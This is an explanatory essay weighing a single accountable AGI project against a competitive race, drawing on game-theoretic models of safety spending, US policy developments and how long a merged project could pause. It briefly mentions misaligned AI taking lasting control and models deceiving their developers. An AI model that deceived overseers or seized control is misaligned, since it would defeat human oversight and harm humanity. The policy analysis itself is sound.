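# Is One Accountable AGI Project Safer Than a Competitive Race?

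## What a single AGI project would be, and where the idea stands

Several private companies, most of them American, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. Since about 2024, some analysts, officials and industry figures have discussed replacing this competition with a single project run or licensed by a government or group of governments. Supporters expect that one project would be under less pressure to hurry and would be easier to guard and supervise. Critics expect that it would concentrate too much power, remove the outsiders who might notice its mistakes, and alarm other countries into racing harder. The United States has never tried this arrangement with AI, so both sides rely mostly on reasoning about how it would work and on older programmes such as the Manhattan Project, the secret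 wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs.

### The terms

Developers build modern AI models in stages. In the first, pre-training, a large network of adjustable numbers running on many thousands of specialised chips learns from an enormous body of text and other data. Later stages, called post-training or fine-tuning, adapt the network to particular uses. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. "Compute" means the chip capacity used throughout this process. A frontier model is at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached.

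Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend, including when nobody is watching it. Nobody yet knows how hard this will be for systems more capable than their makers. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Anthropic, a leading AI developer, as placing the difficulty of building safe advanced AI anywhere "from very easy to impossible". If alignment fails badly enough, it could lead to an AI takeover, in which misaligned systems gain lasting control at humanity's expense.

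Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive work. A takeoff of a few weeks would leave a project hardly any time to find and fix a fault, while one of many years would also give outsiders, regulators and rivals time to find it.

### One project, or several under rules

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) is one of the fuller comparisons of the two arrangements. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson wrote it for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They call development centralised when only one project does pre-training. Under this definition, a government that licenses five developers, inspects their safety work and blocks a training run it thinks too dangerous is regulating a market rather than centralising development. A government that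 licenses only one developer has created a single project, even if it doesn't call it that.

A commenter on *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* argued that if a central body decides who may train which models, when and by what methods, very heavy regulation amounts to centralisation in the respect that matters for safety. This is partly right, since such a regulator would hold much of the control over pace that advocates of a single project want. But the two arrangements still differ in how many organisations have the technology. Five licensed developers would mean five sets of weights to steal, five technical staffs able to recognise a fault in someone else's system, and five sellers of the product, while a single project would have one of each. Most of the arguments on either side depend on the number of organisations, which is a good reason to define a single project narrowly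 and treat licensing several developers as a separate policy.

### The forms on offer

Hadshar and Davidson say existing developers could become one project either by merging or by all but the leader shutting down. Both would need substantial involvement from the US government. They say this involvement could range up to effective nationalisation, but they think the lower end of that range is more likely.

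The project at the upper end, which Hastings-Woodhouse analyses, is under the government's direct control. She suggests that Washington might achieve this without formally taking over any company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive compel firms to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence, and lets the president control the distribution of essential materials, services and facilities. If the government used those powers to take up the computing capacity that frontier training needs, nobody else could train a frontier model, even if the law still allowed them to. A literal reading of the Act seems to permit this, though she notes that people dispute whether it is feasible, especially without the approval of Congress or the courts.

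A government-backed merger would leave the work in a company or joint venture, with the state as sponsor, main customer or part-owner. A licensed private monopoly would go further, giving one firm the sole right to train frontier models under a regulator. American antitrust law is an obstacle to both. Hadshar and Davidson also sketch a narrow variant, in which the single project may do only pre-training and safety testing and must share models close to its best with several private companies, which would fine-tune them and sell access. Companies would then still compete in everything except the most dangerous step. It is unclear how long this limit would hold, because it would rest on policy, which is easier to reverse than a market with real rivals.

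The international version is a consortium of governments. Its proponents have usually modelled it on the Manhattan Project or CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) instead proposes Intelsat, the organisation that set up the first global satellite communications network, arguing that AGI will probably serve commercial purposes more than military or scientific ones. Under "Intelsat for AGI", the United States would make the day-to-day decisions, and the other members would have real influence over a few of them. Forethought describes most of the series as work in progress on a line of research it does not plan to continue.

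These forms would behave differently. A government-run project would combine the state's best security with its coercive powers, and a private monopoly would keep a profit motive that a publicly funded laboratory lacks. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between good and bad versions of either a single project or a competitive field is much larger than the difference between having one project and having several. If they are right, a great deal depends on whether a single project is accountable.

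### What "accountable" would require

An accountable project answers to an outside body that can see what the project is doing and can stop it. If any part of this is missing, little accountability remains. An overseer that lacks information learns about a danger only when everyone else does, and even a well-informed one can only object if it has no authority.

Hastings-Woodhouse, who takes no position on whether a single project is a good idea, describes how the parts might work in practice. She would require technical staff to report on a regular schedule, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever a model shows one of a list of specified capabilities or the project scales up its "effective compute" (chip capacity adjusted for improvements in algorithms) by a set amount. That amount could follow the safety frameworks of private developers. When she wrote, OpenAI's called for new evaluations at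 every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a channel that the US government set up in 1959 to carry urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one.

She proposes a board of technical experts with legal power from Congress to approve or reject key decisions, especially decisions to train a new model or give an AI system wider permissions. Internal auditors would examine how the project manages risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage.

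In listing who should receive the reports, Hastings-Woodhouse places the board within the project's leadership, alongside executive branch officials. The board's independence would therefore depend entirely on the statute and on Congress's willingness to defend it. If the executive ran the project and the board in practice deferred to the executive, the executive would in effect be overseeing its own project.

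Private developers do not pass the test by default either. Hastings-Woodhouse describes American AI development as proceeding with very little government oversight. The only binding federal rule aimed specifically at frontier developers was a 2023 executive order that required them to share safety test results. It was repealed in January 2025, and even while in force it did not require companies to run any particular evaluation. A fair comparison is between the single project a government could actually build and the competition that actually exists, and both may look quite different from what their advocates describe.

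### Two races

Hadshar and Davidson distinguish a race between companies in one country from a race between countries, which discussions of "the race" often conflate. They use "Western" to mean mostly American, because most of Google DeepMind's data centres are in the United States and because they assume that AGI will arrive too soon for anyone outside the United States and China to build it first.

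Merging American AGI efforts into one project would end the race between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the other developers, though teams inside the project might still compete. The race with China would continue. Pooling American compute might lengthen the American lead (the time by which one developer is ahead of the next) and so make it easier to slow down at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by pooling its own compute, and then the lead might not grow.

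Some people back a single project so that development can go more slowly, while others back it because they expect development to go faster. An organisation founded to beat a foreign rival may find it politically hard to stop for safety's sake, even if it has few competitors at home.

### The proposals, 2024 to 2026

The best-known statement of the idea is "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that the US government would start some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028, and suggested that it might be a joint venture of AI laboratories, cloud companies and the state. His dates followed from his forecast for compute. The *Summary of Situational Awareness* explains that he expected effective compute to grow very fast until about the end of the decade and more slowly afterwards.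 The most likely year for AGI therefore fell in the late 2020s, even for someone whose median estimate was later.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Hastings-Woodhouse. The Commission wanted to win the international race, and the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests more consolidation than the Commission asked for. Its specific recommendations included government contracts and funding for several leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Such a programme could leave every American developer in business and give each more money to compete.

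In early 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", a remark reproduced by the discussion site SoylentNews. He said he had thought so for a long time but did not consider it very likely on the current trajectory, and he called a close partnership between governments and companies very important. He was answering questions about OpenAI's new agreement with the Pentagon, and said he had sensed the threat of nationalisation behind many of them. According to Kahn (2026), in Fortune's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*, OpenAI signed the agreement hours after the Department of War blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had wanted guarantees that the military would not use its AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons.

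That threat had some substance. In the same week, the Defense Department had threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which Fortune, as relayed by SoylentNews, likened to "soft nationalization". But using the Act would have given the government some control over one company's output without changing the number of developers. Asked whether OpenAI's contracts would require it to give the military access to an AGI, Katherine Mulligan, the company's head of national security partnerships, said they would not, and that OpenAI controls which models it deploys.

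Public ownership is a separate question, because a state could own all of the AI companies outright and still let them compete. Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*, relayed a Financial Times report from July that Altman was floating a five per cent public stake in each leading AI company. At the end of October, Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for nationalizing the companies, arguing that such a dangerous technology should not be in the hands of oligarchs. Neither proposal would create a single project without a merger.

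A single developer could also emerge without any public decision. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told OpenAI staff in the autumn of 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed for developing AI safely. The headline describes one in which a single firm "Melts Everyone Else's GPUs" (the chips used to train and run AI models). This would consolidate AI development through technical dominance, which would not in itself make the winner accountable.

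### The position in late 2026

The United States still has several competing frontier developers. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates for carrying out the voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors, CNA reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

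Two federal initiatives could be mistaken for an AGI project because of their names or origins. One is the Genesis Mission, a Department of Energy programme that applies AI to scientific research, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The order compares the programme's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, but it gives no one a monopoly on training frontier models. Private developers supply the programme with compute. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, values the compute that several of them have committed at $2.4 billion.

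The other is the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026. Its head is Jay Clayton, who also leads the US intelligence agencies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that the other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and that the group reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its job is to coordinate federal policy, and it has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the role the government should play. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says it will not function as a research laboratory.

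The name is misleading because the administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind. STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026) traces this to Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with the new term in most official writing. The term can therefore apply to routine work. ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan* describes an Air Force command that has a "data and super intelligence officer" and a plan that begins with an inventory of its data. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the Justice Department's own task force, announced in November, coordinates investigations and prosecutions.

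Some supporters of consolidation say that it is coming anyway, so it makes sense to design a good version early. Hadshar and Davidson agree with designing one early but doubt that consolidation is inevitable. They argue that rising training costs should reduce the number of developers, but not necessarily to one. If the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two developers can split the revenue and each still cover its costs. A leader whose AI systems speed up its own research might pull so far ahead that rivals no longer matter, but a government could respond by making the leader sell slightly older models to its competitors. A state can also be deeply involved through contracts and partnerships while several developers keep operating. Events since they wrote fit that last point fairly well, as the US government has moved closer to the companies and they are still competing.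 This is weak evidence, though, because Aschenbrenner's date for a government project has not arrived, and a serious accident or a sudden jump in capability could change the politics quickly.

### The mechanisms at issue

Hadshar and Davidson's own tentative guess is that consolidation would do net harm, because of the power it concentrates. Others weigh the same mechanisms differently, and takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment affect how much each one counts. Consolidation could reduce danger through:

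- weaker pressure to cut spending on safety in order to arrive first;
- the ability to pause without handing the lead to a domestic rival;
- stronger protection for the model weights, with fewer places to defend;
- simpler oversight, since a regulator would have one developer to understand and inspect.

It could add danger through:

- errors that no independent attempt exposes or corrects;
- groupthink and secrecy inside a large programme;
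- the loss of rival developers with the skill and the motive to find fault;
- capture, in which a person or small group gains control of the project and uses it for their own ends;
- provocation of other states, which might speed up their own work, try harder to steal the weights, or resort to sabotage.

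## How competition affects spending on safety

A developer has a limited stock of chips, staff and time. Whatever it uses to test a model, or gives up by restricting what the model may do, can't go toward building the next one sooner. A company with no rivals might accept the delay for its own protection, but a company with rivals has to consider that one of them might build AGI first. Several economists and AI researchers have modeled this trade-off formally. Their models show which assumptions the case for merging depends on, but not how large the danger is. In three of the models, written between 2013 and 2026, racing makes developers less careful, but the three differ on whether five rivals are worse than two. That difference matters here because an American merger would still leave at least one rival abroad.

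### Teams that give up safety for a lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which n teams race to build the first AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. When µ is large, capability mostly decides the race, because the gaps between teams are usually bigger than what a team could gain by dropping its precautions.

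A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much the team minds losing. A team with e = 0 does not care which team succeeds, while for a team with e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own. Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and those wins are now more dangerous, so it loses ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives s = µ/(en), capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity halves the safety level.

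If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a ceiling of 1, so weaker teams take more risk. If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the top two teams matters. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, the most safety it can choose without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to take risks to overtake it.

Putting µ = 2 into the formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

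| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own only | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Going from five teams to two lowers the risk in every row, and halving the enmity between five teams brings much of the same benefit. Armstrong and his co-authors recommend encouraging groups to merge and reducing enmity, including through joint projects. However, five teams can be safer than two when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7 per cent with two teams and 4.0 per cent with five, because only weak teams skimp on safety and a weak team rarely beats four others.

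The result that attracted most attention was that ignorance about capabilities is safest, and that at high enmity public knowledge of everyone's capability tends to be the most dangerous setting. This result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins, which lets a team turn a tiny lead into certain victory, so it is only a limited argument against letting laboratories see each other's progress. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) also lets luck affect who wins. In its model, learning about rivals can raise or lower the risk, because competitors who discover that they are far apart compete less, while those who discover that they are close may cut corners to win. According to the summary of an earlier version, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, public information is worse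 than private information only in highly decisive races, where a small lead in performance nearly settles who wins, and openness about capabilities makes everyone better off in less decisive ones.

That earlier version also drops the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. The more overall safety depends on the loser's precautions, the more dangerous the race becomes, because each side relies on the other's efforts and invests less in its own.

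### When two rivals are worse than ten

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reaches a result that counts against the idea that fewer developers must be safer. In his model, each of N developers chooses x, how loosely it restricts its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger. If even one developer's x crosses a threshold that nobody knows in advance, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the danger depends only on the least careful developer. If nobody crosses it, the developers compete for a prize, and each one's chance of winning is its x^α divided by the sum of x^α across all developers. When α is near 0, the developers have nearly equal chances, and when α is very large, the one with the strongest technology almost always wins.

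A catastrophe is worth −1 to each developer, surviving without the prize 0, and winning π. A developer that is stricter than one of its rivals can relax to that rival's level and gain strength without adding any danger, since the rival is already running the larger risk. So in equilibrium they all settle at the same x. How high they settle depends on the developer with the largest π, because it is always the first to be tempted to go further. For a level x below the maximum to hold, it must satisfy

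[(N − 1)/N²] · [π/(1 + π/N)] · α ≤ ε(x)

where π is the prize's value to that most eager developer. The right-hand side, ε(x), is the survival elasticity, or the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions loosen by one per cent. Polborn's example is a survival chance that drops from 0.6 to 0.588 when x goes from 100 to 101. That is a two per cent fall, so the elasticity is about 2. The left-hand side measures the temptation to loosen. Its first factor, together with α, comes from how much a little extra strength improves the odds of winning against N − 1 equal rivals. The denominator 1 + π/N is what a developer loses in a catastrophe, namely its survival and its expected share of the prize.

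If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe (π = 0.1) and α = 10, the left-hand side is 0 for one developer, 0.24 for two, 0.16 for five and 0.09 for ten. If the danger also rises linearly with x, as in Polborn's worked example, the safest equilibrium carries a 19 per cent chance of catastrophe with two developers, 14 per cent with five and 8 per cent with ten. The risk is highest with two developers because taking a small extra risk is less likely to win the prize against nine competitors than against one, while the catastrophe is just as bad for the developer however many others it also kills.

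These are the safest equilibria, but the developers might not reach them. Maximum recklessness is also always an equilibrium, because a developer that takes more care while the others don't loses strength without reducing the danger. When α is large enough, maximum recklessness is the only equilibrium, even if every developer values the prize far less than it fears the catastrophe.

The zero for a single developer is also somewhat doubtful. Polborn's model is set up for two or more players, and strength is useful in it only for beating the others, so a lone developer has no reason to take any risk. A real monopolist would still profit from a more capable system. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, account for this by having profits grow as a firm's technology advances. Their monopolist keeps developing until the extra profit no longer justifies the extra hazard, and two competing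 firms never stop before that point. A merger would therefore remove the pressure from rivals, but the merged firm could still profit from taking risks to advance its technology.

Polborn proves that two is the worst number of developers when the prize, π, is no larger than 1. With a larger prize, three are worse than two. The left-hand side of his condition is (N − 1)/(N² + Nπ), multiplied by πα. The fraction is 1/(4 + 2π) for two developers and 2/(9 + 3π) for three, and the second is larger when π exceeds 1. Four developers are worse than three only when π exceeds 5. With π = 3 and α = 10, the left-hand side is 3.0 for two developers, 3.3 for three, 3.2 for four and 2.1 for ten. In the straight-line example, this means a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe with two developers and 77 per cent with three, provided the technology can be that dangerous. A large prize therefore changes which number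 of developers is worst, but its main effect is to make the race very dangerous for any number of developers.

Polborn considers it a mild assumption that the prize, π, is below 1. At π = 1, a developer would be willing to trade surviving without winning for a coin toss between winning and the end of the world, and few people would accept that trade. The assumption is reasonable for a person who counts their own death as a loss. It is less obviously reasonable for a company, which as a business can lose no more than its own value but might gain several times that by winning an AGI race.

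### A fixed pool of resources

Polborn also co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), whose model supports the opposite conclusion. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of doom but delays AGI. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI tends to come sooner and carries a higher risk.

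They also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI, counting the risk of catastrophe, turns from positive to negative for each firm, yet the firms race anyway. In an article about the work from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part, so it "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar result, called the "suicide region". Waiting does not protect a firm if its chance of total loss is the same whether it waits or rushes. In that model, raising the damage from a catastrophe makes the region larger. A company that believes AGI may kill everyone can therefore still have a selfish reason to build it as fast as possible.

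Giving every firm more compute always brings forward the expected arrival of AGI, but its effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then spend on safety as well as capability. This complicates proposals to limit compute across the board. Dziuda describes a possible combination of policies that would reduce the number of competitors and then support those that remain. This is close to what some advocates of consolidation want, though it could still leave several developers.

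### Why the models disagree about adding firms

In Polborn's earlier model, restrictions use up no resources, and a newcomer arrives with its own technology. The newcomer makes everyone else's gamble less likely to pay off, and it adds no danger if it behaves like the others, because the danger depends only on the loosest restrictions. In the later model, firms share a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms moves resources away from safety. The earlier model fits better if new entrants bring their own chips and researchers, and the later one fits better if they mostly take them from existing laboratories.

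A single project and a competitive race also differ in how much of the danger from its own speed each developer takes into account. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models laboratories that each divide their compute among customers, a fixed amount of safety research, and research that makes AI more capable. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys them all. Gan first assumes that total danger at a given speed does not depend on the number of laboratories. Each entrant then makes the race worse, because every laboratory is responsible for a smaller part of the danger. In his illustrative scenario, two laboratories put 11 per cent of their compute into capability research and run a 53 per cent risk of catastrophe, three put in 50 per cent and run a 75 per cent risk, and four put in 95 per cent and run an 81 per cent risk.

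Gan then assumes that each laboratory adds the same danger however many others there are. Under this assumption, the reward for racing peaks at three laboratories and then declines. Some algebra shows that Gan's expression for the effect of the contest is the same function of N and the prize as the left-hand side of Polborn's condition. Gan's prize is worth three times what a losing laboratory keeps, so π = 3, and Polborn's formula also peaks at three laboratories for that value. But Gan adds up the danger from every laboratory, while Polborn counts only the least careful one. Total risk therefore keeps rising in the cases Gan calculates, from one laboratory to five, even where each laboratory slows down.

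More rivals can make each developer more cautious while making the world less safe. Polborn's result is a good reason to doubt that going from five developers to two would make each more careful, but a much weaker reason to think that ten would be safer overall than one, unless the nine additional attempts to build a dangerous technology add no danger of their own.

### Signs of the trade-off in practice

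These models are hard to test because nobody can observe the same industry both with and without competition. Most of the available evidence is what companies and their staff say about their own choices.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to check its newest models for dangerous capabilities, down from months previously. People familiar with the work attributed this to pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of competitors. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true. Testing time is a poor measure of how much testers find, because a week of automated testing may find more than a month of manual work did two years earlier.

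A change at Anthropic is more direct evidence. In February 2026 the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. Armstrong and his co-authors derive a similar rule for a race with public information, in which the leader's safety rises with its lead over the runner-up.

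Executives have also described the problem in public. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange from the World Economic Forum in January 2026, in which an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, and he answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said he would prefer that too, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Such statements are easy to make, and blaming rivals is convenient for a company that wants to go fast anyway. But they fit Bueno de Mesquita's observation that firms may favour industry-wide rules because common constraints relieve the pressure on each of them.

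All of this makes it plausible that competition reduces safety effort, but it doesn't show how much of that effort a single project would restore. Competition can also raise standards where customers punish visible failures, an effect that the models by Armstrong et al. and by Polborn don't include. A single project ordered to beat China could also shorten its tests for the same reason a company does.

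### Teams racing inside one organisation

A merged project might keep several teams working on different approaches and give the best computing allocation, the promotions and the credit to whichever succeeds first. There is little direct evidence on how such teams would treat safety, but the model by Armstrong and his co-authors suggests that the number of teams and the enmity between them would matter. The number of teams could stay the same while enmity fell, since people who share an employer and a reward should mind less when a colleague succeeds.

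Suppose five companies become five teams in one government project, and each knows how capable the others are, as is likely within a single project. With µ = 2, the risk of disaster was 67 per cent at full enmity. It falls to 45 per cent if the merger halves enmity, and to 22 per cent if enmity drops to 0.2. The benefit of merging therefore depends on how the project treats the losing teams. Letting them keep their jobs, their compute and a share of the credit removes much of the incentive to skimp on safety. If the project shuts them down instead, its teams have the same incentive as competing companies.

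Sharing research may matter even more than sharing the rewards. Gan considers an ideal form of open source, in which every laboratory publishes its capability findings immediately. No laboratory can then get ahead, and each one's research adds to a danger that it bears in full, so they all slow to the pace they would have chosen jointly. In practice, publication would be delayed and incomplete, and it would give the findings to foreign rivals. A single project could come closer to the ideal by requiring its teams to build on one shared model, without publishing its findings to the world. This is one of the better arguments for a merger, though it depends on teams sharing results even when withholding them might win them more compute.

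If American consolidation left one project in the United States and one in China, N would be two, which is the worst number in Polborn's model when the prize is small. RAND's two-country model covers that case.

### Rules that could slow the race without a merger

If developers move too fast because each fears that the others will go faster, a rule that slows all of them equally should help as much as merging them. In Gan's model, a laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the delay removes enough danger. For three racing laboratories, that month must lower the cumulative hazard (a running total of the danger) by about 0.083. Of this, 0.0025 reflects ordinary impatience for profits, 0.005 arises because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger from its own speed, and 0.075 comes from the contest for the prize. A rule that binds all three would leave only the 0.0025 from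 impatience. Setting N = 1 (a single laboratory) in Gan's formula for racing laboratories gives the same figure, so in this model one merged laboratory and three laboratories under a common speed limit would choose the same pace.

In the scenario, that pace lengthens the final period of development from 18 to 69 months and cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 6 per cent. A rule that may add at most 12 months lowers the risk to 47 per cent, slightly better than the 53 per cent that results from a merger of three laboratories into two.

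The percentages deserve little weight. Gan borrows the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose figures are judgements. He also sets the strength of the contest so that three laboratories will put half their compute into capability research. His ideal rule would allow only 0.06 per cent, nearly a halt, and it maximises the laboratories' own payoff, leaving out customers and everyone else. The equivalence between a merger and a common rule is more reliable, since it follows from the structure of the incentives rather than the numbers.

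In Gan's model, raising the share of compute that every laboratory must put into safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the risk only from 75 per cent to about 54, because the extra safety leads the laboratories to race harder. For the same reason, he expects the White House accord of September 2026 not to slow the race. Its audits may reduce risk, but it has no penalties and sets no limit on speed.

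Voluntary restraint by one company is less promising, though the models differ on how much less. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that can credibly commit to going slowly leads its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, a small amount of restraint by one laboratory slows its rivals only if the prize is large enough relative to what a losing laboratory keeps. With three laboratories, Gan's chosen numbers put the prize exactly at that threshold, so rivals do not react to small restraint.Kept up on a larger scale, restraint slows them somewhat, but much less than a common rule would.

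A mutual halt also requires each company to know what the others are doing. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that can stop permanently, each of which would like to stop if the other did. If each sees the other stop immediately, development always ends at a bounded level. If each learns of the other's stop only after a long delay, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If the delay is short enough, they do stop, after overshooting by an amount roughly proportional to the delay. A regulator could therefore help without merging companies, by inspecting training runs and promptly telling each company what its rivals are doing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), another model of two firms, suggests that the regulator would have to start early. In that model, evenly matched firms pause while their systems are only a little beyond what safety research can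 handle, but race once they are far beyond it.

Other policies would change what a developer gains or loses by racing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that private liability, if designed correctly, can deter unsafe deployment even when the danger is existential. This would be hard to achieve, because no court could collect damages after such a catastrophe, so the company would have to bear the cost beforehand. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve welfare in some environments. According to UChicago Harris, a government-sponsored project that put safety ahead of speed could encourage private competitors to be more careful. Unlike consolidation, which would remove several developers, such a project would add one to the market.

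All of these policies depend on a government that can detect violations and is willing to enforce the rules against companies it may also want to win. After a merger, the government would not have to check that several domestic rivals were complying, but someone would still have to set a speed limit for the remaining project. Neither a national speed limit nor a national merger would bind foreign competitors.

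## Whether a single project could pause, and whether it would

Some supporters of consolidation consider the ability to pause its greatest benefit. A merged American project's lead over its nearest foreign rival would limit how long it could pause without being overtaken. Whether it would choose to pause is a separate question that is harder to answer from theory.

### Spending a lead on safety

In this argument, a developer well ahead of everyone else keeps working until its systems approach the point where losing control of them could be catastrophic. It then stops making them more capable and uses its chips and researchers to study them, improve their alignment and tighten security. It resumes when it has solved enough of the problems, or when its nearest rival has almost caught up. In a note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson place the crucial period between human-level AI and superintelligence,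 when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is particularly valuable.

Stopping much earlier would waste the lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to deceive anyone significantly or act coherently in the world, so researchers had little to study. By September 2026 he believed that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment. This is one executive's judgement, but it gives a rough idea of how long a useful pause might be.

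Competing companies can't pause for nearly that long without falling behind. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A company that stopped for six months would probably fall behind another American company, while a single project might still be first after the same pause.

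A project with a lead could also slow down instead of stopping. If it leads by L months and continues at a fraction f of its rival's pace, the rival catches up after L/(1 − f) months. A nine-month lead therefore allows a nine-month pause or 18 months at half speed. But at half speed the project would make nine months' worth of progress in that time, which might take it well into the dangerous stage. Slowing down is better than pausing only if safety researchers mainly need time, or need to see somewhat more capable systems.

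### How long a pause the project could afford

The formula assumes that the rival's pace doesn't depend on the leader's, which is probably too pessimistic. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and that it would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. Chinese laboratories train on the outputs of American models, copy proven American methods, and pick up leaked or published ideas, so they would have less to copy if the leader slowed down. ChinaTalk therefore expects that restricting American developers' compute or their use of automated research would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it.

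Merging would lengthen the lead by letting one project use chips now divided among several companies. The lead would grow less than proportionally with the number of chips, because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute was growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, doubling a project's chips would equal log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of a year's progress, a little under four months. Merging five companies of equal size would add about eight months. This rough calculation ignores the faster research on algorithms that extra chips would allow. It also assumes that the project could use all of the chips together, although the companies built their data centres to different designs.

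Forethought lists bureaucracy and reduced innovation among the things that might slow a merged project, but doesn't estimate by how much. If they made it 20 per cent slower, it would lose almost five months over two years, more than it gained by doubling its chips. Because this delay grows every month and the gain from pooling doesn't, a merger adds most to the lead if it happens shortly before the project plans to pause. But a late merger leaves little time to set up a board, train inspectors and pass the laws needed to make the project accountable.

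Together, these estimates suggest that a merged project might have between 10 and 20 months to spare if the merger went smoothly and China didn't pool its own compute in response. That would roughly cover the year or two that Amodei has in mind, but Lifland (2026) would consider it far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, he argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and therefore probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate with China. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. If he is right, no national project could gain enough time by itself.

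### What the Manhattan Project did when Germany dropped out

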